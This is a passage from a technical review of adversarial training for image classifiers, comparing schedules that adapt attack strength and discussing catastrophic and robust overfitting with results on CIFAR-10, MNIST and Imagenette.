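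Cheng and colleagues had checked for masking with up to 500 PGD steps and with examples transferred from an ordinarily trained network, but neither check exposed the problem. Extra steps don't help much if the loss gives PGD poor directions, and examples from ordinary networks are usually weak against adversarially trained ones.

### A minimum loss

Methods that stop at the boundary make examples weaker when an image is easy to attack. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Strength-Adaptive Adversarial Training*, also make them stronger when an image is hard to attack. Their rule sets a minimum loss ρ and enlarges the budget until the attack reaches it:

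$$\delta_i=\arg\min_{\delta}\ \ell(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),y_i)\quad\text{such that}\quad \ell(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),y_i)\ge\rho$$

The search starts with a budget of zero. It raises the budget by 2/255, takes up to three PGD steps, and repeats until the loss reaches ρ or the budget reaches a maximum. If the original image already has a loss of at least ρ, no attack takes place.

Suppose the attack on the two-pixel classifier uses budget increases and steps of 0.02, with ρ = 0.9. Starting from (0.5, 0.5), the attack reaches a loss of 0.796 at a budget of 0.08 and stops at 0.10, where the loss is 0.913. If the classifier then becomes more robust, with a margin 0.5 higher everywhere, the worst loss within a budget of 0.10 falls to 0.644. The attack now continues to a budget of 0.14, where the loss is 0.916.

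With a fixed budget, training examples cause less and less loss as the network becomes more robust. Yu and colleagues' main argument is that a network with limited capacity then specialises in resisting weak attacks and gets worse at resisting strong ones. They think this causes robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls on test images late in training while still rising on training images.

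In this argument, "weaker" means lower loss. An attack with a fixed budget may still find the worst example in that budget, and adversarial training is supposed to lower the worst-case loss. The argument is therefore a reason to train with a larger budget than the one in the test, but it doesn't show that the attack has stopped solving the inner problem.

The researchers tested the two halves of the rule separately on CIFAR-10, with a PreAct ResNet-18 and a test budget of 8/255. One version only weakened examples that passed the minimum loss. The other only strengthened examples that fell short of it. In the table, the AutoAttack columns give accuracy at the best checkpoint and at the end of training, and the other columns refer to the best checkpoint:

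| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.02 | 52.59 | 48.23 | 42.88 |
| Weakened, ρ = 1.5, maximum 8/255 | 82.97 | 52.87 | 45.54 | 42.77 |
| Strengthened, ρ = 1.7, maximum 14/255 | 76.37 | 56.31 | 48.86 | 47.17 |

Weakening the examples has little apparent effect on robust accuracy under PGD-20 but lowers it by 2.7 points under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint. Most of the other methods in this section weaken examples in a similar way, so their reported gains under PGD may not hold under AutoAttack.

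Strengthening the examples greatly reduced robust overfitting and raised accuracy at the end of training by 4.3 points. At the best checkpoint, the gain was only 0.6 points, and clean accuracy fell by 5.7 points. The comparison doesn't include a network trained with the same budget, larger than 8/255, for every image, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on adapting the budget.

Training failed to converge when ρ exceeded 2.2. A network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of ln 10 ≈ 2.30, so training with a minimum loss close to that value does little to move the network beyond guessing.

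Yu and colleagues also found that some images never reached the minimum loss, even with a budget of 255/255. That budget allows an attack to turn any image into any other, including one that the network confidently assigns to a different class. PGD must therefore have failed to find high-loss examples that existed, at least once the network had learned to classify ordinary images.

### Learning the attack settings

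All of these rules rely on a signal that a person chose. *LAS-AT* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) instead trains a second network to choose the attack settings. This strategy network takes an image and outputs probabilities for budgets from 3/255 to 15/255, step sizes from 1/255 to 6/255, and attacks of 3 to 15 steps. PGD then uses settings drawn from those probabilities.

The strategy network learns to maximise

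$$\mathcal{L}_0=\mathcal{L}_1+2\,\mathcal{L}_2+4\,\mathcal{L}_3$$

$\mathcal{L}_1$ is the classifier's loss on the training example. The classifier then takes one trial update on that example. $\mathcal{L}_2$ is minus the updated classifier's loss on a standard PGD-10 example, and $\mathcal{L}_3$ is minus its loss on the unaltered image. The reward therefore favours examples that are hard for the current classifier and that improve it when it trains on them.

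Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong attack gives a training loss of 1.5, and that the updated classifier has losses of 1.10 on the PGD-10 example and 0.60 on the unaltered image. The reward is 1.5 − 2.2 − 2.4 = −3.1. A weaker attack might give losses of 1.2, 1.05 and 0.50, for a higher reward of −2.9, so the strategy network would learn to prefer it.

Choices such as the number of steps have no gradient, so Jia and colleagues use REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning. It tries a sampled choice and then changes the choice's probability according to the reward:

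$$\nabla_\phi J\approx\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}_0(x^n)\,\nabla_\phi\log p_\phi(a^n\mid x^n)$$

Here φ stands for the strategy network's parameters, and $a^n$ is the choice of settings for image $x^n$.

Even without a hand-written schedule, the strategy network went from using the whole range of budgets early in training to mostly using a few large ones by the end. This supports the idea that useful examples get stronger over time. But $\mathcal{L}_1$ directly rewards a high loss, so some shift towards larger budgets would be likely even if that shift did not improve the final classifier.

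On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet, Jia and colleagues report these accuracies. AWP is a method that also perturbs the network's weights during training:

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with early stopping | 85.17 | 55.08 | 51.69 |
| Friendly | 87.97 | 49.86 | 47.48 |
| Learned settings | 86.23 | 56.49 | 53.58 |
| AWP | 85.57 | 58.13 | 53.90 |
| AWP with learned settings | 87.74 | 60.16 | 55.52 |

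Early stopping here means keeping the best checkpoint instead of the last one. The learned settings raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.9 points for standard training and 1.6 points for AWP, and clean accuracy rose for both. The evidence for this method is better than for most others in this section because the gain holds under AutoAttack.

Jia and colleagues also found that their method did better than a random search over the same range of settings. They did not test whether the settings need to depend on the image. A control for this could use the same mix of budgets as their method in each epoch but assign them to images at random.

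On a ResNet-18, $\mathcal{L}_1$ alone gave most of the benefit. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 49.06% with $\mathcal{L}_1$ and 49.89% after adding the two terms based on the trial update. Training took 365 minutes, compared with 261 for standard adversarial training. Updating both networks equally often took 1,378 minutes, so the 365-minute run presumably updated the strategy network only once for every 40 classifier updates.

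### Step size in one-step training

Training with a single attack step is much cheaper, but it leaves no intermediate steps at which to stop. The size of the step then has to control the strength. Ge, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training*, set it from a running average of the network's past performance on each image:

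$$c_i^t=\alpha\,c_i^{t-1}+(1-\alpha)\,p_y(x_i')$$

Here $p_y(x_i')$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class on the adversarial example in epoch t. A high average means the network has handled attacks on this image well for some time. The method ranks all training images by this average and spreads the step sizes evenly between a minimum and a maximum. If the range were 4/255 to 12/255, the image in the middle of the ranking would get a step of about 8/255. This adds negligible computation because training already produces the probabilities.

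A more recent one-step method, *SORA* (2026), also adapts the step size. At large budgets, this is meant to avoid catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on one-step attacks suddenly loses nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255, accuracy under PGD-10 was 27.12% with SORA, compared with 8.86% with ATAS and 0.00% with MultiGrad, two other one-step methods.

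Adaptive steps weren't necessary to avoid the collapse, though. N-FGSM, which adds random noise before the attack step, reached 29.23% with the same budget, but its clean accuracy was 61.20%, compared with 67.66% for SORA. At the usual 8/255, the two methods were almost equal under PGD-10, with 48.64% for SORA and 48.73% for N-FGSM.

### How the signals compare

With two classes, the first mistake, the probability gap and the loss are one signal. A mistake begins where the gap is zero and the loss is 0.693, and the gap and the loss rise together from there. Yu and colleagues' usual minimum loss of 1.5 would correspond to a gap of 0.55.

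With more than two classes, a perturbation that causes an error can have a lower loss than one that doesn't. In the ten-class construction from Robey and colleagues, a harmless perturbation has a loss of 2.21, while one that causes an error has a loss of only 0.71. A rule that stops once the loss reaches 1.5 would stop at the harmless perturbation and continue past the harmful one. The friendly method with τ = 0 would do the opposite.

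The methods also differ in cost and in where they end:

| Signal | Computation, compared with standard training | What the rule keeps fixed | Does it end at the full inner maximisation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mistake (friendly) | Less | Number of steps after the mistake | Only for images that the attack can't break, or breaks late |
| Probability gap (P-SAT) | Slightly less | Confidence of the mistake, for a given λ | Yes, at λ = 1 |
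| Curvature (H-SAT) | About 50% more | Share of images changed at each step, for a given λ | Yes, at λ = 1 |
| Individual budget (Balaji and colleagues) | Two or three attacks per image | Closeness to the decision boundary | No |
| Individual budget (Cheng and colleagues) | About the same | Closeness to the decision boundary | Only for images with the maximum budget |
| Minimum loss (Yu and colleagues) | Up to 21 steps per image with a maximum of 14/255 | Loss | Only for images that stay below the minimum |
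| Learned settings (Jia and colleagues) | About 40% more time | Nothing | Not necessarily |

"Full" here means a complete PGD run with the intended budget, which can still miss the true maximum.

The methods differ most in how they treat images that are hard for the network. The friendly method, P-SAT and the individual budgets give these images weaker examples, while some other forms of adversarial training emphasize them more. Ge and colleagues pointed out this contradiction and tested both approaches on CIFAR-10, using TRADES because it has separate weights for accuracy and robustness. They changed the robustness weight for the 30% of training images with the lowest running averages, and then for the 30% with the highest.

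Reducing the weight on the hard images raised clean accuracy more, and lowered robustness less, than reducing it on the easy ones. Increasing the weight on the easy images raised robustness more, and lowered accuracy less, than increasing it on the hard ones. These results favour weaker training on hard images and stronger training on easy ones. A method that only weakens its examples does just the first of these, which on its own reduced accuracy under AutoAttack in Yu and colleagues' experiment.

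## What goes wrong when training examples are too weak or too strong?

Training on weak examples can destroy a network's robustness within an epoch. Full-strength examples can stall learning at the start of training and cause overfitting late in training. Because these failures happen at different times, they constrain different parts of a strength schedule.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training with FGSM takes one attack step per image, so it needs much less computation than training with PGD. At first, the network usually withstands both attacks about equally well. Then, often within one epoch, accuracy under PGD falls to nearly zero while accuracy under FGSM jumps, sometimes above clean accuracy. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting, and one-step training rarely recovers from it.

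FGSM creates an adversarial example by taking one long step from the original image. Training on that example lowers the loss there, but doesn't directly lower it at the points in between. The network can therefore learn to have a loss that rises partway along the step and falls again before the end. PGD takes smaller steps, so it can find the high-loss points that FGSM skips.

In *SORA* (2026), Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network that had collapsed in this way. Under FGSM, its accuracy was 38.17% with a budget of 3/255 but 91.33% with a budget of 5/255, so the smaller attack reduced accuracy far more. Under PGD, accuracy was below 0.2% with either budget. They call this "epsilon overfitting", because the network has learned to resist steps of particular lengths.

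The two-pixel classifier's loss also rises and then falls as FGSM moves further from the image (0.5, 0.5). It increases from 0.554 to 0.624 at a step of 0.0625, but at a step of 0.2 it is below its starting value. FGSM training with a budget of 0.2 would therefore use an example easier than the unaltered image. Such examples become more common during catastrophic overfitting, and training on them tends to distort the loss surface further. Multi-step training is safer but can still fail, as it did with the SVHN network that overfitted to PGD-10.

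### How SORA chooses a step size

SORA tries to end its single step at the top of the bump. It approximates the loss along the FGSM direction by a parabola:

$$\ell(x+\alpha p)\approx\ell(x)+\alpha\|g\|_1+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,p^{\top}Hp$$

Here g is the loss gradient at the starting point, p is its sign, α is the step size, and H is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixels. If the parabola bends downwards, it peaks at $\alpha^*=-\|g\|_1/(p^{\top}Hp)$. Computing H would take too long, but the gradient g′ after a trial step of size α is roughly g + αHp. Substituting this gives

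$$\alpha^*=\frac{\alpha}{1-p^{\top}g'/\|g\|_1}$$

For the two-pixel image, a trial step of 0.1 gives g′ = (0, −1.35). With p = (−1, 1) and ‖g‖₁ = 2.13, the formula gives a step of 0.1/1.63 = 0.061, close to the best value of 0.0625. The loss there is 0.624, compared with 0.598 after the full FGSM step. But the worst point in the budget, with a loss of 0.913, lies in a different direction, so no step size along p can reach it.

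The second gradient takes almost no extra compute, because the network already makes a backward pass through the adversarial example to update its parameters. It comes too late for the current batch, so SORA uses it for the next one. SORA keeps a running average v of the ratio $p^{\top}g'/\|g\|_1$ and limits the next steps to the smaller of 0.02/(1 − v) and twice the budget. Each colour value then gets a random step between zero and this limit. With a budget of 8/255, SORA shortens the steps only when v falls below about 0.68.

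This ratio is closely related to the first-order stationary condition. For an FGSM example without a random start, the stationary score is $\epsilon(\|g'\|_1-p^{\top}g')$, so a gradient that turns away from the original direction lowers the ratio and raises the score. A sudden rise in the score could therefore also be a warning sign of collapse. Teymourian and colleagues tracked a similar quantity, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. In one FGSM run, the cosine began to fall about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

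They also trained CIFAR-10 networks with four budgets, using SORA and three other one-step methods. ATAS adapts the step size to the size of the gradient. MultiGrad changes only pixels whose gradient signs agree across several random starts. N-FGSM adds large random noise before a fixed step. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under PGD-10, in per cent:

| Method | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
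|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAS | 90.63 / 61.53 | 87.25 / 41.91 | 86.89 / 12.08 | 83.89 / 8.86 |
| MultiGrad | 87.56 / 66.49 | 80.62 / 43.33 | 73.50 / 36.65 | 74.87 / 0.00 |
| N-FGSM | 87.40 / 66.44 | 79.05 / 48.73 | 69.36 / 37.54 | 61.20 / 29.23 |
| SORA | 87.85 / 66.86 | 79.90 / 48.64 | 72.18 / 37.32 | 67.66 / 27.12 |

MultiGrad kept 36.65% accuracy at 12/255 but collapsed completely at 16/255, so a method that works at one budget can fail at a slightly larger one. SORA and N-FGSM avoided the collapse at every budget.

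The CIFAR-10 results provide little evidence about adaptive step sizes, because at 8/255 SORA used its maximum step limit for almost all of training. This made it effectively one-step training with random step sizes. The adaptive rule mattered much more on PathMNIST, a set of small images of colorectal tissue. Removing it lowered accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.56% to 17.23%, while removing the random sampling made almost no difference. Under AutoAttack, SORA's accuracy on PathMNIST was 35.54%, compared with 1.90% for N-FGSM.

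Halving N-FGSM's usual step size raised its PathMNIST accuracy to 37.08% under PGD-10 but lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 48.73% to 39.84%. SORA has the practical advantage of using the same settings for all datasets. But Teymourian and colleagues chose two of these settings using PathMNIST, and raising the constant from 0.02 to 0.05 cut SORA's accuracy on that dataset to 19.90%.

A schedule can therefore start with one-step examples if it varies their size or direction and includes checks for collapse. Accuracy under the training attack can't reveal a collapse, because it rises when the network fails. A short PGD test on a few images, or a comparison of the two gradients, would be a better basis for deciding when to move to stronger attacks.

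### Why a large budget makes training less smooth

Strong examples cause a different problem, which is that the gradient used to update the network's parameters can change abruptly. In *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) traced this to the inner maximisation, the search for the worst example within the perturbation budget. When the parameters change slightly, the worst example can jump to a different place, and the gradient then jumps too.

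To derive a limit on this jump, take two sets of parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, and let x₁ and x₂ be the worst versions of the same image for each. Write G(x, θ) for the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters. The gradients of the worst-case loss are then G(x₁, θ₁) and G(x₂, θ₂). Adding and subtracting G(x₁, θ₂) gives

$$\begin{aligned}
\|G(x_1,\theta_1)-G(x_2,\theta_2)\|
&\le\|G(x_1,\theta_1)-G(x_1,\theta_2)\|+\|G(x_1,\theta_2)-G(x_2,\theta_2)\|\\
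&\le L_{\theta\theta}\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+L_{\theta x}\|x_1-x_2\|\\
&\le L_{\theta\theta}\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+2\epsilon L_{\theta x}
\end{aligned}$$

The constants $L_{\theta\theta}$ and $L_{\theta x}$ limit how fast G changes with the parameters and with the input. The last line holds because two points within ε of the same image are at most 2ε apart. The first term vanishes as θ₁ approaches θ₂, but the second stays proportional to the budget ε. In ordinary training ε is zero, so the gradient changes smoothly.

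Liu, Salzmann and colleagues illustrate the effect with a model that has one parameter θ, one input x = 1 and the loss ln(1 + e^{θx}). With a perturbation budget of ε, the worst input is 1 + ε when θ is positive and 1 − ε when θ is negative. The slope of the worst-case loss therefore jumps by ε at θ = 0, from (1 − ε)/2 just below it to (1 + ε)/2 just above it. With ε = 0.6, the slope jumps from 0.2 to 0.8. With ε = 1.2, it jumps from −0.1 to 1.1, so the loss rises in both directions from θ = 0, and training settles there, on a model that ignores its input. They prove that the same happens to any linear classifier when the budget is large enough.

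They also argue that these jumps can keep the gradient from shrinking to zero, however long training lasts. The proof in the appendix of *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* contains an algebra error. It bounds the probability that the gradient exceeds $\gamma\epsilon L_{\theta x}$ by 4/(γ² − 2γ + 4), but the preceding line gives 4/(γ − 2)². The corrected bound is weaker and gives no information unless γ is above 4, though it still allows larger gradients with larger budgets.

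In CIFAR-10 experiments with adversarial budgets from zero to 8/255, larger budgets produced smaller gradients during the first 2,000 parameter updates, and the networks were slower to leave their poor starting point. During the last 2,000 updates, larger budgets produced larger gradients, and the parameters kept fluctuating.

The inequality helps explain the bouncing but not the slow start, which looks more like the result about models that ignore their input. A schedule that begins with a small budget can help a network start learning, but once the budget reaches its full size, the term $2\epsilon L_{\theta x}$ is as large as in standard adversarial training.

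### The budget schedule and its results

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues increase the budget from zero to its target value and then hold it there. The linear version, for epoch d of a training period with D epochs, is

$$\epsilon(d)=\min\left(\epsilon_{\max}\,\frac{d}{D},\ \epsilon_{\text{target}}\right)$$

For CIFAR-10, the target was 8/255 and $\epsilon_{\max}$ was 16/255, so the budget reached its target halfway through the period. In a 200-epoch run, the budget was 4/255 at epoch 50 and 8/255 from epoch 100 onward. A cosine version rises more slowly at first, reaching 2.3/255 by epoch 50.

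In some CIFAR-10 runs, they reset the budget and the learning rate after epochs 100 and 150, saved a network at the end of each period, and combined the three networks' predictions. The table compares accuracy, in per cent, under a constant budget and under the linear schedule. The MNIST target was 0.4, and both APGD attacks used 100 steps.

| Network | Budget | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Square |
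|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | Constant | 98.44 | 84.82 | 85.30 | 80.42 |
| LeNet, MNIST | Linear | 98.94 | 86.09 | 86.83 | 82.95 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Constant | 71.75 | 41.82 | 41.35 | 45.63 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Linear | 76.44 | 42.26 | 41.61 | 46.34 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Constant | 81.38 | 42.74 | 43.40 | 49.41 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Linear | 81.45 | 44.31 | 44.55 | 50.34 |
| Three ResNet-18s, CIFAR-10 | Constant | 79.00 | 49.71 | 49.02 | 53.16 |
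| Three ResNet-18s, CIFAR-10 | Linear | 79.74 | 50.27 | 49.32 | 53.53 |

The schedule improved every result in the table, though most gains in robust accuracy were small. For a single ResNet-18, it added between 0.9 and 1.6 points. Combining three networks added several times as much, even with a constant budget, but tripled the computation needed for each prediction. The cosine version gave similar results, apart from a slight drop in accuracy against the DLR attack on a single VGG.

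Part of the gain may also come from a reduction in robust overfitting, because the single-network results are for the last epoch. A network that trains at full strength for only the second half of a run has less time to overfit. Comparing the best checkpoints would help separate this effect from that of a better start.

The schedule's clearest benefit was that networks on MNIST trained stably across a wider range of learning rates. Gradually raising the learning rate while keeping the budget constant did not help in the same way. This supports starting with weaker examples when the final budget is large or the network is small, since small networks are more likely to get stuck.

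### Starting with ordinary training

*Ignition Phase* tests a more abrupt schedule. Wang, Liu and colleagues train the network on unaltered images for some epochs, then switch directly to full adversarial training. They got the idea from work on datasets with many rare classes, where starting with ordinary training had made adversarial training more stable.

They report robustness equal to or better than that of standard adversarial training, higher clean accuracy, and 8% to 25% less training computation. With PGD-10, an adversarial epoch takes about 11 forward and backward passes per image, while an ordinary epoch takes one. If the total number of epochs stays the same, replacing 9% to 28% of the adversarial epochs with ordinary ones would reduce computation by about 8% to 25%.

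Their explanation for the robustness is less convincing. They adapt Shi and Liu's bound on the final adversarial loss. Their version adds up the distances the training examples move from round to round, weighting every move equally. But this sum gives no reason to prefer an abrupt switch, because if the examples move in a straight line, one jump of size ε adds as much as ten jumps of ε/10. Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest that ordinary training makes the network's internal features less sensitive to such shifts, but networks with only ordinary training are the most easily fooled by small perturbations.

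The practical result doesn't depend on this theory. If networks do as well after a sudden switch as after a gradual increase, the intermediate strengths are unnecessary, and the early phase can use as little compute as possible. The usual advice to increase strength gradually would then be mostly a precaution for difficult cases, such as large perturbation budgets.

### Are hard images to blame for late overfitting?

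Training on full-strength examples can start well and still lead to robust overfitting, a late fall in robust accuracy on test images. The fall usually begins soon after the first cut in the learning rate. Rice, Wong and Kolter described the problem in 2020 and found that common remedies for overfitting did no better than stopping early. The two main explanations seem to attribute it to opposite kinds of training examples.

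Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, attribute overfitting to hard training images. They rank the training images by each image's average loss under PGD over all epochs. The hardest include unusual images, ambiguous images and some with wrong labels.

In one experiment, researchers trained ResNet-18 networks for 200 epochs on three class-balanced sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The network trained on the easiest images showed no robust overfitting. The one trained on random images overfitted, and the one trained on the hardest images did barely better than guessing on adversarial test images. Longer training and different optimisers didn't help. With FGSM or ordinary training, the hardest images did much less harm.

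This experiment shows that the hardest images are poor training material by themselves, which is unsurprising if many are mislabelled or atypical. It doesn't show that they cause overfitting when the other 40,000 images are present. To investigate that, Liu, Huang and colleagues trained on the full dataset and tracked the loss of each difficulty group. The loss on the easy images fell first. Late in training, the loss on the hard images fell fastest, just as robust accuracy on the test set got worse. The timing fits their explanation, although the learning rate cut could have caused both changes.

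They also estimated an upper limit on how fast each network's output can change with its input. This limit was 12 times as high for the network trained on the hardest images as for the one trained on the easiest when the budget was 2/255, and 39 times as high when it was 8/255. Stronger attacks therefore seem to make hard images more harmful, which agrees with their theoretical results for simpler models.

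Reducing the influence of hard images worked better than removing them, because networks still benefited from more data if training stopped early enough. In a fast training method that reuses perturbations from earlier epochs, Liu, Huang and colleagues weighted each example by the probability the network gave the correct class, which raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.48% to 46.15%. Replacing the fixed labels with targets that partly followed the network's own past predictions raised it to 51.17%. The individual budgets of Balaji and colleagues work similarly, giving harder images smaller perturbations.

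### Or are small losses to blame?

In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and left out examples according to their current loss. Robust overfitting disappeared when they left out small-loss examples but remained when they left out large-loss ones. They conclude that a fixed attack becomes too weak for some images as the network improves, and that training on these weak examples causes the overfitting. Strength-adaptive training rests on a similar argument.

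The two tests weren't symmetrical, because the researchers removed small-loss examples from the start of training but large-loss examples only from epoch 100. Besides removing weak attacks, dropping small-loss examples stops training on any image as soon as the network has learned it well, which amounts to early stopping for each image separately.

Leaving out examples wastes data, so Yu, Han and colleagues also tried to raise any loss below 1.5. One version simply scales up the loss. The other shifts the network's weights in a direction that raises the loss on those examples, and trains the network from there. For a PreAct ResNet-18, the accuracies in per cent were:

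| Training | PGD-20, best | PGD-20, last | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.29 | 44.43 | 47.99 | 42.08 |
| Scaled loss | 56.90 | 56.87 | 28.12 | 26.93 |
| Shifted weights | 58.48 | 57.65 | 50.70 | 50.32 |

Scaling the loss almost eliminated the late decline, but the network was far less robust under AutoAttack throughout. Steady accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a method has solved robust overfitting. Shifting the weights improved robustness under AutoAttack by 2.7 points at the best checkpoint and 8.2 at the end. Robustness fell when the researchers raised the threshold above 1.5, which suggests that applying the change only to examples with small losses helps.

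### How far the two explanations conflict

Much of the conflict comes from measuring difficulty in two different ways. Liu, Huang and colleagues use the average loss over the whole run, while Yu, Han and colleagues use the loss at the current moment. Suppose an image has a loss of 3.0 for the first 100 epochs and 0.5 for the next 100. Its average loss is 1.75, which could easily place it among the hard images, but at epoch 150 it counts as a small-loss example.

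Yu, Han and colleagues provide evidence for this interpretation. They separated examples whose losses were already small before the learning rate fell from those whose losses became small afterwards, and found that the second group caused most of the robust overfitting. The network learned these images late, as one would expect if they were hard. Both sets of experiments therefore fit the idea that overfitting comes from driving down the loss on images that the network was slow to learn.

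If fitting hard images causes overfitting, removing large-loss examples from epoch 100 onward should help, yet overfitting remained. This may be because the network then fit moderately hard images whose losses were below the cut-off. Researchers could test this by removing the late-learned images in one run and an equal number of always-easy images in another, then comparing both networks under AutoAttack.

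The two explanations also lead to different schedules. The results from Liu, Huang and colleagues favour weaker attacks or lower weights for hard images late in training. The results from Yu, Han and colleagues favour stronger attacks, or some other added difficulty, once an image's loss becomes small. A schedule could do both, since images with persistently high loss need different treatment from images with low loss. Neither explanation supports attacking every image with the same strength until the end of training, unless training stops early.

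### When there are few training images

The best final strength may also depend on the amount of data. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) proved in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* that, for one kind of attack and a small dataset, a larger perturbation budget during training always makes a linear classifier less robust.

In their setting, one feature reveals the class and all the others are random noise. The class feature is r/2 for one class and −r/2 for the other, and the attack can change only this feature. There are fewer training examples than noise features. If training uses budget $\epsilon_{\text{tr}}$, the classifier's error under attack is

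$$\text{robust error}=\Phi\left(-\frac{r/2-\epsilon_{\text{tr}}}{\varphi}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and φ depends on the data and the test budget but not on the training budget. With 50 examples, 1,000 features, r = 12, noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a test budget of 4, a typical value of φ is 2.24. The robust error is then about 0.4% with ordinary training and about 19% with a training budget of 4, even though this matches the test budget.

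This happens because the attack moves the two classes closer together in the only useful feature. With so few examples, the classifier can also separate the classes by chance differences in the noise, and it relies on those more as the useful feature gets weaker. The classifier becomes less sensitive to the attack but makes many more mistakes overall.

Clarysse and colleagues saw the same reversal on small subsets of CIFAR-10 when the attack covered a 2-by-2 block of pixels with a black mask. With more images, adversarial training was better again. The proof covers attacks that directly target the information about the class, which L-infinity perturbations often don't do. So for the usual budgets, the proof is a reason to try a lower final strength when data are scarce, such as when fine-tuning on a handful of images per class. It is not evidence that a lower strength will work better.

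## Do strength-based schedules hold up under stronger attacks?

In 2021, Sitawarin and colleagues tested several strength schedules on ten combinations of dataset, network and perturbation budget. They measured robustness with AutoAttack, which counts an image as robust only if four different attacks all fail. Compared with standard adversarial training, the stationary-score schedule produced less robust networks in all six cases on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but more robust ones in all four cases on MNIST and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The comparison wasn't neutral, because it included the researchers' own methods, H-SAT and P-SAT.

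### Results against an early-stopped baseline

Sitawarin and colleagues kept the checkpoint from each run with the highest accuracy on attacked validation images, which makes standard training much harder to beat. In Yu and colleagues' experiments on strength-adaptive training, the standard network's accuracy under AutoAttack fell 5.4 points between its best epoch and its last. A schedule that only delayed robust overfitting would therefore look like a real improvement if the baseline were taken from the last epoch.

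The table shows clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack, both in percent, for a budget of 8/255. The small network is a PreAct ResNet-20 and the large one is a WideResNet-34-10.

| Training | CIFAR-10, small | CIFAR-10, large | CIFAR-100, small | CIFAR-100, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.67 / 45.19 | 86.18 / 49.72 | 51.76 / 21.93 | 60.77 / 24.54 |
| TRADES | 80.50 / 45.77 | 88.08 / 45.83 | 54.73 / 20.17 | 58.27 / 23.57 |
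| Stationary score | 81.83 / 42.97 | 86.72 / 45.38 | 54.65 / 20.85 | 54.71 / 20.35 |
| Customised | 86.46 / 21.69 | 89.61 / 34.78 | 49.29 / 13.13 | 62.84 / 16.82 |
| H-SAT | 81.85 / 44.88 | 85.56 / 47.25 | 56.64 / 22.25 | 61.33 / 25.43 |
| P-SAT | 83.99 / 44.54 | 86.84 / 50.75 | 57.90 / 22.93 | 62.95 / 24.56 |

The stationary-score schedule lost 1.1 to 4.3 points of robust accuracy compared with standard training. P-SAT did best overall, mostly because it raised clean accuracy. Its largest gain in robustness was one point, and on the small CIFAR-10 network it was slightly less robust than the baseline.

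The researchers report no repeated runs. In three runs with a similar network, Yu and colleagues found a standard deviation below 0.15 points under AutoAttack, so a one-point gain is probably not due to the random seed alone. P-SAT's gain of 0.02 points on the large CIFAR-100 network is negligible.

Some of the stationary-score schedule's deficit may come from its timing. Its threshold fell to zero over the first 80 of the 100 epochs, so it was still 0.25, half its starting value, when the learning rate was first cut at epoch 40. Standard training is often at its most robust soon after that cut, but the schedule was still weakening its examples then. On MNIST, Imagenette and the larger CIFAR-10 budgets, Sitawarin and colleagues found that reaching zero earlier improved the results, but they kept the original timing for the table above. They adjusted their own methods more freely, for example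 by moving P-SAT's increases in difficulty to earlier epochs on the large network.

### Larger budgets and other datasets

These are the results for MNIST, Imagenette and the larger CIFAR-10 budgets, again with clean accuracy first:

| Training | MNIST, 0.3 | MNIST, 0.45 | Imagenette, 16/255 | Imagenette, 24/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.07 / 85.47 | 11.22 / 11.22 | 49.10 / 28.00 | 42.55 / 21.05 | 63.66 / 23.78 | 41.68 / 15.21 |
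| TRADES | 98.98 / 90.70 | 97.36 / 0.00 | 78.05 / 8.90 | 68.50 / 1.90 | 68.70 / 17.20 | 58.83 / 5.74 |
| Stationary score | 98.93 / 92.24 | 97.98 / 65.71 | 66.20 / 30.30 | 52.50 / 24.50 | 57.28 / 18.94 | 31.21 / 14.36 |
| Customised | 99.46 / 0.00 | 99.39 / 0.00 | – | – | – | – |
| H-SAT | 99.01 / 80.71 | 98.35 / 54.10 | 69.10 / 35.45 | 47.50 / 27.75 | 64.27 / 23.19 | 49.85 / 13.35 |
| P-SAT | 99.16 / 92.00 | 97.87 / 58.50 | 72.20 / 31.25 | 62.15 / 20.00 | 66.99 / 22.42 | 52.58 / 12.24 |

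The difference is largest on MNIST with a budget of 0.45. An attack with this budget can darken white pixels to 0.55 and brighten black ones to 0.45, which leaves a tenth of the original contrast. Standard training produced a network that gives the same output for every image, while all three schedules produced substantially robust networks. The true robust accuracies may be lower than the table shows, because attacks on MNIST networks tend to miss more errors at large budgets.

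The stationary score may help here because it has a flaw: it is low whenever the loss is nearly flat, whether or not the attack has converged. The loss is nearly flat when a network gives almost the same output for every image. The attack then stops after a single step of 0.02 from a random start, so the network trains on digits with little more than random noise added. These digits are easy enough to learn from that the network gets out of the flat region.

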